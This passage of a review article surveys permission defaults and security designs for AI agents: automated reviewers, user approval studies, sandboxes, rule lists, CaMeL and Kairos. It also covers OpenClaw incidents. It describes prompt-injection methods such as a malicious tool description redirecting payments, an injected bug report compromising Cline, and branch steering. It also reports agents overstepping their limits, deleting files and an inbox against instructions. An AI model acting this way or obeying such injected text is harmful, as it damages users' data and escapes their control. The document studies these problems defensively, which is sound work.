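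Deliberate attacks are a harder test. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, wrote artificial attacks for Anthropic and withheld some of them. The reviewer missed 12% at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it. The new version caught about half of the withheld attacks that the old one had missed, which suggests that the improvement wasn't limited to examples Anthropic had seen.

### Automated review becomes the default

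On 7 August 2026 Anthropic announced that new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans would use the automated reviewer by default. The change took effect on 14 August. Enterprise customers, and those using Claude through Anthropic's API or another company's cloud, still had to turn the reviewer on, but Anthropic planned to make it their default within about a month. On 22 October Anthropic said the reviewer would become the default in most Claude apps the following week for Pro, Max and Team subscribers.

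Anthropic makes the reviewer, designed the comparison and sells the product. It also gains when agents work longer without stopping, and it reports that Team and Enterprise customers who adopted the reviewer completed about 25% more code changes. These interests don't make the results wrong, and the gap between 143 and 937 is too wide for modest flaws in the test to explain. An independent repeat of the test that counted wrongful blocks would still be useful, especially since Anthropic's figures cover only Claude Code and give no direct evidence about people who use the other apps to sort mail or book travel.

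Under the new default, the reviewer is stricter than having no checks, which some users had chosen. It also ignores broad rules that would let almost any command run. But it is looser than reading every prompt, and Anthropic conceded in an earlier post that users who did so are arguably worse off with it. The company still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

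### When people write the rules themselves

Michael and Roesner found that commercial agents often make users choose between frequent prompts and a reviewer they can't adjust. Users could instead set rules in advance. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested whether such rules protect people outside the software industry.

Yan recruited US residents through an online testing panel, paid each of them $10, and had 113 participants after exclusions. Each supervised a simulated assistant through the same day of travel preparations, which took about 11 minutes. The assistant attempted 18 actions, with no outside attacker involved. Eleven were part of the job, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport, and seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading the user's private messages.

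The participants worked under one of three designs:

- Approval of each action: 34 people allowed or refused all 18.
- Automatic judgement: 44 people saw only the actions that a model had marked as doubtful. The model let eight actions run and referred ten to the participant, including all seven cases of overreach. It never refused an action itself.
- Standing rules: 35 people first chose "do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, which were spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information.

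| | Approval of each action | Automatic judgement | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on decisions and rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Share of overreach prompts approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

Standing rules blocked the least overreach. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than approval of each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than automatic judgement, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. People completed nearly all the necessary actions under every design.

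The rules did little because people rarely used them to decide anything in advance. Of the 140 rules, 114 were "ask me first", 16 were "never" and 10 were "do it automatically". When the assistant asked, participants mostly said yes. Of the 148 overreach actions that ran under standing rules, participants approved 133 when asked, and 15 ran automatically.

Some of this caution about fixed rules was reasonable, since a person who never lets the assistant spend money can't use it to book the ride. But that doesn't explain the choices about private information. All the attempts to access it were overreach, so "never" would have blocked no legitimate requests, yet 23 of the 35 people chose "ask me first" and ten chose "never". They couldn't have known this in advance, however.

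The reason people with standing rules approved more of what they saw is less clear. Those who chose "never" dropped out of the count of prompts, which left more permissive people in it. That can't be the whole explanation, because the group let more overreach through even when automatic blocks were counted in its favour. People who had set a rule may have felt that the assistant was already working within limits, but this can't be tested with Yan's data. Participants felt equally in control under all three designs, so feeling in control is a poor guide to how protected people are.

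Approving overreach isn't always a mistake. Yan defined overreach by the assigned task, not by what participants wanted, and a person may like an idea the assistant had. Nearly everyone allowed one of the seven actions, a call to the airport to confirm the flight. Excluding that call, people approved 32% of overreach prompts when they reviewed every action and 61% under standing rules. Before the task, all participants had answered questions about similar actions. In the standing-rules group, people approved 24 of the 56 overreach prompts that concerned something they had said the assistant should never do.

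The group with the most prompts blocked the most overreach, which casts some doubt on the idea that fewer prompts make people more careful. Eighteen decisions may be too few for fatigue to set in, since the lowest blocking rate in Anthropic's test came after 50. But cutting the prompts from 18 to about ten didn't improve people's judgement of the ones that remained.

Yan first assigned people at random, then added participants only to the standing-rules group. The original sample of 94 gave a similar result, with standing rules 25 points behind approval of each action. The money and messages were imaginary, and people might guard their own more closely. The rules were very broad, and narrower ones might have led more people to commit.

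A real product would also need software to work out which rule applies to each tool. Yan built one that uses a language model to sort tools by their descriptions. When a simulated user banned a kind of action, the software failed to block 14% of the tools that could perform that action. These errors didn't affect the experiment's results, because it used fixed categories, but in a real product they would let some tools perform actions the user had set to "never".

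### Offering narrower choices

In *Options, Not Clicks*, Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026) tried narrower permissions. Their software, ConLeash, sits between the agent and its tools. When an agent tries to email a brochure, an ordinary prompt offers "allow" or "always allow", and "always allow" covers every future email to anyone with any attachment. ConLeash offers permissions limited to particular files and recipients. It then allows later actions within those limits and prompts the user again only when an action would cross them.

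Sixteen people tried ConLeash's prompts and ordinary prompts, using each kind on three tasks. Before the study, three said they read prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "always allow" just to make prompts go away. They chose a lasting permission in 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash, compared with 13.3% with ordinary prompts, and 15 of the 16 preferred ConLeash. Nearly 42% of the agent's tool calls fell within a permission the person had already given and needed no prompt.

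So people will commit to a rule when it is narrow enough, which fits Yan's suspicion about broad categories. But these figures show which kinds of permission people chose, not how many harmful actions they refused. The 16 participants, recruited through university mailing lists and LinkedIn, also can't represent ordinary users. And when an agent tries to go beyond a narrow permission, the limit helps only if the person reads the new prompt.

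Li and colleagues also replayed 50 real work sessions by six developers, with 1,435 tool calls. They counted 291 calls that went beyond what the user had previously authorised, such as deleting a folder in a different project. ConLeash caught 278 of these, and Anthropic's automated reviewer caught six. The test used ConLeash's own definition of a boundary, and the reviewer was designed to stop dangerous actions, not unfamiliar ones. The test also predates the August version. Still, the result shows that when a user replaces her own limits with a general judgement of danger, actions outside those limits can go through. For example, an automated reviewer may classify deleting a local folder as routine, even though the owner cares a great deal which folder is deleted.

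### Predicting what the user would allow

Software can learn from people's past answers instead of asking them for rules. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, recruited 205 people in the United States and asked them to train an imaginary personal assistant. For each of 20 requests, participants decided whether the assistant could share particular data with a tool, either once or always. A quarter of the requests included data that the tool didn't need.

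Participants often shared unnecessary data, and only 3% never did. When they believed an unneeded item was necessary, they shared it about 78% of the time. They were more careful with sensitive information, to the point of withholding their social security number in 46% of the cases where the tool needed it.

Wu and colleagues then built a model that predicts a person's decisions from her earlier ones, facts such as her age and attitude to privacy, and the choices of similar people. It was right 85.1% of the time. Accuracy rose to 94.4% on the quarter of requests where the model was most confident, but a user who relied only on those predictions would have to decide the other three quarters herself.

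The 85.1% should be compared with the 69% that a program would have scored by always answering "allow", since people had allowed 69% of the requests in the test data. Without any record of a person's earlier decisions, the model scored 66.9%, slightly below that 69%. With the person's answers to one to four earlier queries, it scored 77.7%. The test left out every answer in which the person wanted the assistant to ask again next time, and those are probably the hardest to predict.

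Accuracy also counts both kinds of mistake equally, but they aren't equally harmful. If the model wrongly predicts "deny", the user has to answer a question or give the agent some data herself, whereas if it wrongly predicts "allow", a stranger may get her passport number, and she can't take it back. The model wrongly allowed 15.2% of the requests that people would have refused, and about 7% of its "allow" predictions were wrong.

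Suppose answering a prompt takes the user ten seconds, and she would answer correctly. Letting the model allow the request saves her those ten seconds every time but wrongly releases data 7.2% of the time. The saving is worth it only if the average wrongful release causes her less than about 139 seconds of trouble (10 ÷ 0.072). That may be true of her taste in films but not of a medical letter, so a well-designed assistant would predict her answer only for data that does little harm if it leaks, and ask about the rest.

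The model's mistakes with sensitive data were mostly wrongful refusals, which are better than wrongful grants. It refused 87.5% of the requests for payment details that people would have allowed. Its errors also varied between users. It made no wrongful grants for 37% of them, but for one user with inconsistent preferences it was right only 49% of the time.

Even a perfect prediction of a user's choices would reproduce her habit of sharing more than the tool needs. Wu and colleagues' model could save her the effort of answering, but a system that enforced least privilege would sometimes have to deny permissions she would have granted.

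### Simulated users

Testing every design on people is slow, so some researchers simulate the users. In *Janus*, Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) built a test system for comparing ways to involve the user. They tested six permission assistants in three scenarios, with three simulated users in place of human participants. They found that user input could considerably strengthen privacy and security, and that help from AI could reduce the effort of deciding, but no design was best in every case.

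One of their examples shows why automated review can't completely replace the user. Someone emails to ask for the details of a family reunion. The user may be the only one who knows whether the sender is a cousin or a stranger, so asking her is useful. Asking her to approve an obscure shell command is less useful, because a model may understand the command better than she does.

Turan's *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats human attention as a limited resource. In its model, each request makes the reviewer a little more likely to approve the next one without thinking, so a system that asks about everything can be less safe than one that asks only about the riskiest actions. This result comes from the model's assumptions about fatigue, not from observing people. Simulations like these can show which designs are worth testing but not how quickly real users tire, and Yan's participants didn't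 become more careful when they had fewer prompts.

### What gets through in 100 requests

The measured rates are easier to compare on a common example. Suppose an agent makes 100 requests, two of which are dangerous, and a person has a chance *b* of blocking each dangerous one. The expected number of dangerous requests that get through is 2 × (1 − *b*). If the two decisions are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − *b*².

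| Who or what decides | Dangerous requests blocked | Number that get through | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers, whole study | 13.6% | 1.73 | 98% |
| Anthropic's testers, early in a session | 17% | 1.66 | 97% |
| Anthropic's testers, after 50 or more prompts | 5% | 1.90 | Over 99% |
| Automated reviewer, same commands as the testers | 89% | 0.22 | 21% |
| Automated reviewer, 52 real cases | 83% | 0.34 | 31% |
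| Yan, approval of each action | 59.6% | 0.81 | 64% |
| Yan, automatic judgement | 53.9% | 0.92 | 71% |
| Yan, standing rules | 39.6% | 1.21 | 84% |
| Wu and colleagues' prediction model | 84.8% | 0.30 | 28% |

Comparing rows from different studies doesn't show which design works better, because the studies measured different things. The commands in Anthropic's test were clearly dangerous, most of the overreach in Yan's study was mild, and Wu and colleagues counted data that the person would have refused to share. Yan's participants may have blocked more than Anthropic's testers because their prompts described each action in plain language, or because a lounge pass is easier to judge than a shell command.

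At the measured rates, Anthropic's reviewer would wrongly block fewer than one of the 98 harmless requests. People approving each action in Yan's study would refuse about six, and the prediction model would refuse 14 or 15. Anthropic did not publish how often its testers refused harmless requests.

The rate of two dangerous requests in 100 is invented, and the real rate is probably much lower. If it were two in 10,000, a person whose agent makes 100 requests a day would let a dangerous one through about every 58 days, assuming she blocked the same share of them as the testers did. The automated reviewer would let one through about every 15 months, which is still too often if the request is to delete a mailbox that has no backup.

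## Tests of technical limits on agents

Many of the proposals in Michael and Roesner's review use deterministic enforcement, in which fixed code limits what an agent can do. For example, the code might block every attempt to write outside a Receipts folder. It applies the rule the same way every time, whereas a person or a second model checking requests will miss some dangerous ones. But somebody has to set the limit in advance, and a limit that is too tight stops the agent from finishing its work. A useful test therefore has to measure both how many harmful actions a limit stops and how many tasks the agent still completes.

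### Overreach without an attacker

Agents can do damage even when nobody is attacking them. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents 500 scenarios in which a harmless request gives a coding agent the chance to do too much. In one, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder that contains two junk files, two project files and an old backup with the only copy of some passwords. A careful agent would delete the junk and ask about the rest. Claude Code, running Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 model, deleted all five files.

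The researchers ran four products about 7,500 times in total and used fixed code to check the records for actions outside the request. The table shows the share of runs with at least one such action for the three models that worked in every product.

| Product | Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax M2.7 | GLM 4.6 | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% | 69.9% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% | 71.6% |
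| Codex | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% | 73.5% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% | 74.8% |

Sonnet 4.6 overreached in 1.1% of runs in one product and 27.7% in another, so the software around a model can matter more than the model. OpenHands, which tends to stop and ask whether to continue, overreached least and still completed the most tasks. But the researchers left out its runs that timed out, which may make its results look better than they should.

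These rates don't show how often agents overreach in everyday use, because the researchers kept only scenarios in which a reckless agent would do more damage than a cautious one. A person rechecked 50 runs and found that about a quarter of the runs the code had flagged were false alarms, all from one type of scenario. *SNARE* (2026) reports a higher overall rate, 19.51%, but it adapts its scenarios to provoke overreach. Both tests date from May 2026, and newer models may behave better.

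An instruction such as "don't delete anything except junk" helps limit what an agent touches, though how much it helps is uncertain and the agent can still ignore it. In a separate set of 76 scenarios, Qu and colleagues gave Claude Code each request with and without a statement of its scope. Removing the statement raised Sonnet 4.6's rate from 3.9% to 15.8% and GLM 4.6's from 0% to 17.1%. In a wider set of scenarios that also differed in other ways, the effect on GLM 4.6 was only 2.6 percentage points.

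### How often prompt injection works

Models have become much better at ignoring instructions hidden in what they read. Most research on defences measures this with AgentDojo, a test in which an agent handles simulated banking, chat, travel and office work. It has 97 ordinary tasks and 629 cases in which an attacker has planted an instruction. *ATrust* (2026) reports that attacks succeeded in 46.71% of cases against an undefended agent running OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and in 8.32% against one running the newer Kimi K2.5. But newer models aren't always more resistant. The rate was 10.80% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, also from 2024, and 51.17% for the later Qwen3-Coder.

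The best models of 2026 do better still, including when they control a browser, as the first section's results for Anthropic's Opus 5 show. Rates from different tests aren't directly comparable, but the older figures in the rest of this section overstate the danger from a leading model today. Most of them come from models on which a third or more of the attacks succeeded.

Attacks with a low success rate can still succeed often if there are enough attempts. If each attacker has a 2.0% chance of success, the rate in one of the Opus 5 tests, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attackers succeeds is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which passes one half at 35 attackers. An attacker can also send the same email to many people. If it works on one agent in 10,000, sending it to a million mailboxes produces 100 successes. A limit outside the model matters in these cases because it still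 applies after the model has made a mistake.

### A sandbox around each tool

A sandbox for the receipts agent would contain the Receipts folder and a connection to the mail server, but not the user's photographs, so the agent couldn't leak them from inside the sandbox.

*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) runs each MCP server in its own sandbox. MCP servers are small programs that supply an agent with tools, and they usually run with all the user's authority. Under AgentBound, each server comes with a list of the kinds of access it needs, such as reading files or using the network, in a vocabulary adapted from Android's permissions. The user then limits each kind to a particular folder or web address. The server's container starts with no access and adds only what the list and the user both allow.

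To test AgentBound, the researchers wrote a malicious server that tried to steal a private login key. Without a sandbox, the theft succeeded. With the network blocked, the server could read the key but not send it, and in the full sandbox it couldn't read the key at all. They then tried 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from public collections. AgentBound stopped the attacks from eight servers and some of those from a ninth, but failed against the other five.

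The failures show that a sandbox can't prevent the misuse of actions it permits. One server offered a clock tool whose description contained instructions for the model to redirect payments made with a different tool. The clock tool stayed inside its sandbox, and the payment tool did what it had permission to do. Similarly, if the receipts agent may send mail, a sandbox can't block leaks by email while allowing notes to the accountant.

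The sandbox caused little delay, adding a few hundred milliseconds when a server started and less than one millisecond to each operation afterwards. Bühler and colleagues did not measure how many tasks an agent completes inside it, so the amount of work lost to the sandbox is unknown.

The burden of these limits depends largely on whether the permission lists are right. The researchers had a model write lists for 296 popular servers and sent 96 of them to the servers' developers. About three quarters didn't reply. Of the 21 who gave a verdict, 17 accepted the list unchanged, which gives the paper's accuracy figure of 80.9%. The researchers also wrote lists for 48 servers by hand, and the model's lists matched these on 787 of 816 permissions. Most of the model's errors were missing permissions, which would break a tool but not expose the user.

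Even a correct list of permissions can allow broad access. By the model's count, 83.1% of the servers need outgoing network access and 74.1% need to read files, so at least 57% need both, and a program with both can read a file and send it to another computer. The protection comes mainly from the second step, in which the user picks the folder and the address, but people don't make that kind of decision reliably.

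### A permission list checked at each tool call

Rules can also apply to individual tool calls. For the receipts task, a list of rules might let the agent call the tool for saving attachments only when the destination is the Receipts folder. The list would contain no rule for sending mail, so the software would refuse any attempt to send it.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to draft such rules from the user's request. Fixed code then blocks any call that no rule allows. As the agent learns more, the model proposes changes to the rules. If a shop has sent a link instead of an attachment, for example, the agent needs a rule for opening web pages. A solver, a program that can prove logical statements, checks whether the new rules would allow anything the old ones didn't. Changes that only narrow the agent's access take effect at once, and any other change needs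 approval. A malicious email might lead the model to propose a rule for sending mail, but the solver would detect the added access and the rule would need approval.

In the researchers' tests on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before. The researchers approved every proposed expansion automatically to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the initial rules and each expansion, no attack succeeded. However, the researchers assumed that this person would never give the agent unlimited use of a sensitive tool, making the reviewer much more careful than the paid testers who approved 86% of dangerous commands. Only 6% of changes needed a decision, so a user would see few prompts.

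Progent did less well in later tests. Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *Kairos*, reran it with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to compare it with their own system. Attacks succeeded 11.5% of the time, down from 47.0% without a defence, and the agent completed 78.2% of ordinary tasks, down from 82.7%. They also cite results from AgentDyn, a set of 60 open-ended tasks in which the agent finds out what it has to do as it goes along. Under attack, an agent with Progent completed 5.8% of these tasks, compared with 55.5% for an undefended agent. A rule list works well when the request shows what the job involves, as it mostly does with receipts, but badly when the agent has to find that out along the way.

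The code enforces its list even when the list is wrong. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) makes this criticism of Progent, whose guarantees hold only if its rules are correct and complete. It adds that hostile text in a tool's results may lead the update step to loosen the rules. The solver shows any loosening, but someone still has to refuse it.

### Separating the reader from the planner

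CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), keeps text in an email from changing the agent's plan by dividing the work between two models. The planner sees the user's request but never the emails. It writes a complete program before the task begins:

1. Search the mailbox for messages with receipts.
2. For each message, ask the reader for the date, shop and amount.
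3. Save the attachment in the Receipts folder.
4. Add the three values to the spreadsheet.

The reader processes the emails but has no tools. It can only fill in values in the planner's program, so it can't act on an instruction to forward the bank's messages. The worst a hostile email can do here is put a false amount in the spreadsheet.

CaMeL is the most secure of the systems compared here, but it also reduces task completion the most. In Hempel and colleagues' rerun with GPT-4.1, 0.2% of attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but the agent completed only 38.0% of ordinary tasks, less than half as many as it completed without a defense. Both the design and the model date from 2025, and a better planner would probably complete more. But some tasks can't be planned without first reading the data they depend on. If the user asks the agent to do whatever her accountant's latest email requests, the plan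 depends on an email that the planner isn't allowed to see. Hempel and colleagues left CaMeL out of the open-ended test for this reason.

Screen control seems an even worse fit, because an agent normally looks at the screen before each click. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) gets around this by having the planner write a program with a branch for each situation it can predict. One branch might handle a cookie notice and another a login page, and the reader identifies which one is on the screen. These plans average about 40 branches, compared with four for AgentDojo tasks.

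The paper's headline result is that a leading model keeps up to 57% of its performance, but that figure counts a task as solved if any of five attempts works. The test used 109 OSWorld tasks that an unprotected agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved. With the two models separated, the agent solved 31 of them (28%) on the first attempt and 62 (57%) within five. Someone who asks an agent to send an invoice wants it to work the first time, and repeated attempts could send the same invoice up to five times.

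The separation also allows an attack that Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. The attacker can't add a step to the plan but may be able to deceive the reader into choosing the wrong branch, for instance with an advertisement that looks like a cookie notice. The researchers tried cross-checks against the page's underlying code and with a second model, but their attacks got past both. Rules on tool calls don't help much either. A rule can forbid a tool named "send email", but a click specifies only a position on the screen, and the same click might log in, delete a file or open an advertisement.

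### Tracking where data came from and may go

Private data can leak through a step already in the plan, even if the planner never sees the emails. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives an example in which the agent reads the user's private notes and a stranger's email, has the reader model draft a reply, and sends it. The email contains a hidden instruction to quote the notes. The reader model includes them in the draft, and the agent sends them to the stranger without taking any action outside the plan.

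Labels for private and public data can prevent this if they carry over to whatever the reader writes. A reply based partly on the private notes is then also labelled private, and a check before sending blocks it. CaMeL includes such labels. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) contrasts them with a sandbox that permits outgoing mail, where an injected instruction can still leak data in a plausible email.

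Labels also record whether a value came from a source the user trusts. In the receipts task, the folder's name comes from the user and the amount comes from an email. A wrong amount would not change what the agent does, so the software can allow it in the spreadsheet. But a folder name or recipient's address taken from an email determines where data goes, so the software should block its use or ask the user.

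Labels usually cause problems by spreading. Once the agent has read one private message, cautious software treats everything the agent writes afterwards as private, and soon the agent can't send anything. *Sightline* (2026) estimates which inputs influenced an output and drops the labels of the others. With a small open model as the agent, it removed half of the unnecessary labels, and a policy that used the remaining labels still blocked all 34 attack actions in the test. *APPA* (2026) gives the agent recovery plans to help it find a permitted way to finish a task after an action is blocked. In one test setting, it completed 69% to 77% of tasks without a successful attack, compared with 36% to 45% for a version of FIDES, an older labelling system. In another test, removing the recovery plans reduced completed tasks to 35%, though still no attack succeeded.

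Hempel and colleagues' own system, Kairos, combines labels with a sandbox. The agent runs in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that connects to the outside only through file and network connections. Software outside the virtual machine checks everything that passes through them. Scripts the agent writes get the same check as ordinary tool calls. Kairos allows an action if its destination comes from a trusted source and the data is permitted to go there. It blocks any action that a fixed rule forbids. It holds all other actions while the agent continues on a temporary copy of the files.

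Kairos holds actions in a copy of the files so that their consequences can show before a second model decides whether to allow them. Suppose an online guide leads a coding agent to install a script that will run automatically later. Many legitimate guides do this, so refusing every such script would block useful work. Kairos lets the agent install it in the copy and carry on. If the script then tries to send away a private key, Kairos blocks the transfer, and the second model can discard the script before it reaches the real files. Some actions can't wait, such as opening a link to a receipt, because the agent needs the page to continue, so the second model has to decide about those in advance.

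The table shows Hempel and colleagues' results on AgentDojo with GPT-4.1. It includes a defence that only repeats the user's request after the untrusted text in the prompt.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0% | 82.7% | 59.8% |
| Request repeated in the prompt | 44.6% | 87.6% | 63.7% |
| Progent | 11.5% | 78.2% | 57.6% |
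| CaMeL | 0.2% | 38.0% | 40.7% |
| Kairos | 2.7% | 85.1% | 69.5% |

Each configuration ran once, so differences of two or three points mean little, but the larger gaps are informative. Repeating the request barely reduced successful attacks. CaMeL stopped nearly all of them but halved the work completed, while Kairos came close to CaMeL's security with no visible loss of work. On the open-ended AgentDyn tasks, Kairos cut successful attacks from 37.8% to 1.7%. Compared with the undefended agent, it completed nearly as many tasks when nobody attacked but fewer under attack (37.1% against 55.5%), because later steps often depended on an action that was still on hold.

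Much of this depends on Kairos's second model. When the researchers replaced it with a strict rule that refused everything on hold, attacks stayed about as rare but completed tasks fell to 42.7%, close to CaMeL's level. So fixed code provided most of the security, and the model's judgement let the agent complete more tasks. That judgement can fail, and against attackers who rewrote their instructions after each failure, 8.8% of attacks succeeded, mostly in tasks where the user had told the agent to follow a document. The benchmarks also simulate their tools, so these scores reflect Kairos's decisions and not the security of the virtual machine around the agent.

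### Rules over sequences of actions

Checks on single actions miss harmful combinations, such as the one in the earlier example, where a medical letter ends up in the accountant's shared folder. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents: Policies on Paths*, argue that the violations organisations care about normally arise from sequences of agents' actions. Reading a database and sending an email are each harmless, but an email sent after reading the database may leak its contents. The paper sets out what a rule must take into account but reports no experiments.

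An ordinary permission depends on who is acting and on the type of action. Kaptein and colleagues add the path, meaning the steps the agent has already taken, and a record shared between agents. A simple rule of this kind for a personal device would refuse the next action if all three of these conditions hold:

- the action would send data to someone other than the user, by mail, over the web or through a shared folder
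- the agent has read a private file earlier in the task
- the user has not approved this particular transfer.

If *P* is the path so far and *a* is the next action, the rule is a function:

π(*P*, *a*) = 1 if *a* sends data out, *P* contains a private read, and the user has not approved *a*; otherwise π(*P*, *a*) = 0

The software blocks the action when the result is 1. The next table compares the rule with permissions that allow both reading the letter and sending messages.

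| Steps so far | Next action | Separate permissions | Rule over the sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Message the accountant | Allowed | Allowed |
| Read the medical letter | Save a copy in a private folder | Allowed | Allowed |
| Read the medical letter | Message the accountant | Allowed | Refused |
| Read the medical letter, then get approval for the message | Message the accountant | Allowed | Allowed |

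The rule takes little computation to enforce, because the software only has to record whether the agent has read anything private and which transfers the user has approved. It doesn't have to reread the whole history before each action.

Kaptein and colleagues also describe a graded version, which divides the sensitivity of the most private item read so far by the highest level on the scale. If an ordinary receipt is level 1 and a medical letter is level 4, the highest, sending something out scores 0.25 after the receipt and 1 after the letter. They combine the scores of several rules with the formula

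*v* = 1 − (1 − π₁) × (1 − π₂) × …

so that scores of 0.25 and 0.2 give 1 − 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.4. They call the result the probability that the action breaks at least one rule. That holds only if each score really is a probability and the rules fail independently, and a ratio of sensitivity levels is no more than a ranking. The yes-or-no version avoids the problem, and Kaptein and colleagues expect most practical rules to take that form.

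A bigger problem is that the rule is too blunt. If the whole mailbox counts as private, then once the agent opens one email, the rule blocks it from putting a receipt in the folder that the user shares with her accountant. The user would have to approve every receipt, which brings back approval fatigue. Tracking the data itself is more precise, because the software can identify the file as coming from a shop rather than the doctor, but it is also harder, because nobody can reliably trace a sentence through a language model.

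A rule over sequences of actions also needs a history that carries over between tasks. An agent might save part of the letter in a notes file on Monday and send the file on Tuesday, in a new task with a clean history. Kairos covers this by giving each file the labels of everything the agent had read before writing it. Two agents can also divide the steps between them, which is why Kaptein and colleagues want a shared record. Finally, the check has to cover every action. An agent that can write and run programs may have ways to act that a list of tools doesn't cover, so the rule can't be more complete than the sandbox the agent runs in.

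None of these limits would have saved the passwords in the untidy folder, because the user asked for a clean-up, the agent had permission to delete files there, and it sent no data anywhere. The tests of AgentBound, Progent, CaMeL and Kairos all involved an attacker or a malicious tool, so they don't show how much ordinary overreach these systems would prevent. A temporary copy like the one Kairos keeps could help if the software held every deletion until the user had looked at the result. She might still approve the deletions without reading the list, but a backup would let her restore the files.

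## Incidents, usage records and interviews

In a laboratory test, researchers choose the files, the attacker and the definition of harm. Evidence from ordinary use comes from news stories, bug reports, forum posts and interviews, and it involves people whose real files and private information were at stake. Comparing each case with the five possible defaults shows which defaults might have prevented the harm.

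### OpenClaw's design and spread

OpenClaw is the main case because so many people have used it with so few limits. According to the security news site Krebs on Security (2026), it came out in November 2025, at first under other names, and spread rapidly in early 2026. It can start work without being asked, and it is most useful when it has access to the user's whole digital life.

*Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenClaw's parts fit together. A program called the gateway runs all the time and receives messages from WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack and other channels. It passes them to the agent, which calls tools for files, the browser and messaging, and any skills the user has added. OpenClaw also stores its conversations, so an instruction hidden in one message can still affect the agent's behaviour days later. With this design,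 a user can text her agent from a train and ask it to file her receipts, but anyone else who can reach the gateway may also be able to give the agent orders.

The agent normally has the full authority of the account it runs under. Its sandbox is optional and was off in the default setup that Pirch and colleagues attacked. James Wilson, technology editor of the security news show Risky Business, told Krebs on Security that far too many people install OpenClaw on personal devices without isolating it first. This is an expert's impression rather than a count, but it is what one would expect if most users keep the default settings.

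Nobody knows how many people use OpenClaw. A developer used it to build Moltbook, a social network for agents. More than 1.5 million agents were registered there in under a week, but one person can register many. The agents had posted just over 100,000 messages, so most had probably never posted.

### The deleted inbox

In late February 2026, Summer Yue, director of safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, said that OpenClaw had suddenly started deleting messages in bulk from her inbox, although she had told it to "confirm before acting". She used her phone to order it to stop, but it carried on until she ran to the Mac it was running on.

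Yue had told the agent to get her approval before each action, but only in the prompt, which the model could fail to follow. If software outside the model had held each deletion for her approval, the agent would have had to stop at the first one. A mail connection without permission to delete would have prevented the deletions even if she wasn't paying attention. A sandbox around the Mac's files wouldn't have helped, because the agent reached the messages through her mail account. Nor would shipping the agent switched off, since she had installed it on purpose.

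Her attempts to stop it also show the need for an emergency off switch, which Feng and colleagues require even at their highest level of autonomy. A chat message is a poor substitute because it works only if the model reads it and complies.

### Exposed servers and third-party skills

Jamieson O'Reilly, who tests companies' security by trying to break in, did what he called a cursory search and found hundreds of OpenClaw control pages open to the internet. An intruder could read months of private messages and the agent's configuration file, including every password and key in it. The intruder could also change the agent's replies before the user saw them, so the user couldn't rely on an approval prompt that arrived the same way.

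The default that matters here is who can connect to the agent, which none of the five covers. If the control page accepts connections only from the same computer, a user who never opens the settings is safe from this intrusion. Limiting the agent's credentials would reduce what an intruder could take but wouldn't keep them out.

O'Reilly also showed how easily an attacker could spread a malicious skill through ClawHub, OpenClaw's public skill collection. One Reddit user reported that developers had installed a skill that secretly took their cloud credentials and login keys. Asking for approval at installation would have done little to prevent this, because the developers wanted the skill. A sandbox that stopped the skill's programs from reading the keys could have prevented the theft.

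### OpenClaw installed without consent

An attack on Cline, an AI coding assistant, installed OpenClaw with full system access on thousands of computers whose users had not chosen it. According to the security firm grith.ai, cited by Krebs on Security, the attack began with a bug report filed on 28 January 2026. The report's title contained an instruction for the AI agent that sorted Cline's bug reports. The attacker then used several other weaknesses to get a malicious package into an official update.

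A user who approved every action Cline took would still have received the update, because it didn't come through the agent's tool calls. Cline's developers could have blocked the first step by denying the sorting agent permission to install software while it read text from strangers. On users' machines, an operating system that gave every new agent its own identity and no initial access to data would have limited the harm. Current Macs do this only partly, because programs started from Terminal share Terminal's access.

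### What OpenClaw's users recommend

*Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* (Akhond, Khatun and Uddin, 2026) examined what OpenClaw users and developers wrote about security between January and July 2026. Two language models searched more than 25,000 Reddit posts, and both flagged 1,218 as possibly relevant. The researchers read these and kept 162, then added 180 security reports from OpenClaw's GitHub page. Of the 521 weaknesses they counted, 35.3% concerned access, such as weak logins and overly broad permissions, and 18.4% concerned exposed data.

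One user had connected OpenClaw to Discord and Telegram and said it began sending messages on Discord and Instagram without permission. A rule blocking every app the user hadn't named would have stopped the Instagram messages but not the Discord ones. Another user's agent got stuck repeating a failed step overnight and used about two million tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for. A spending limit would stop that, but none of the five defaults necessarily would, because each step may be permitted.

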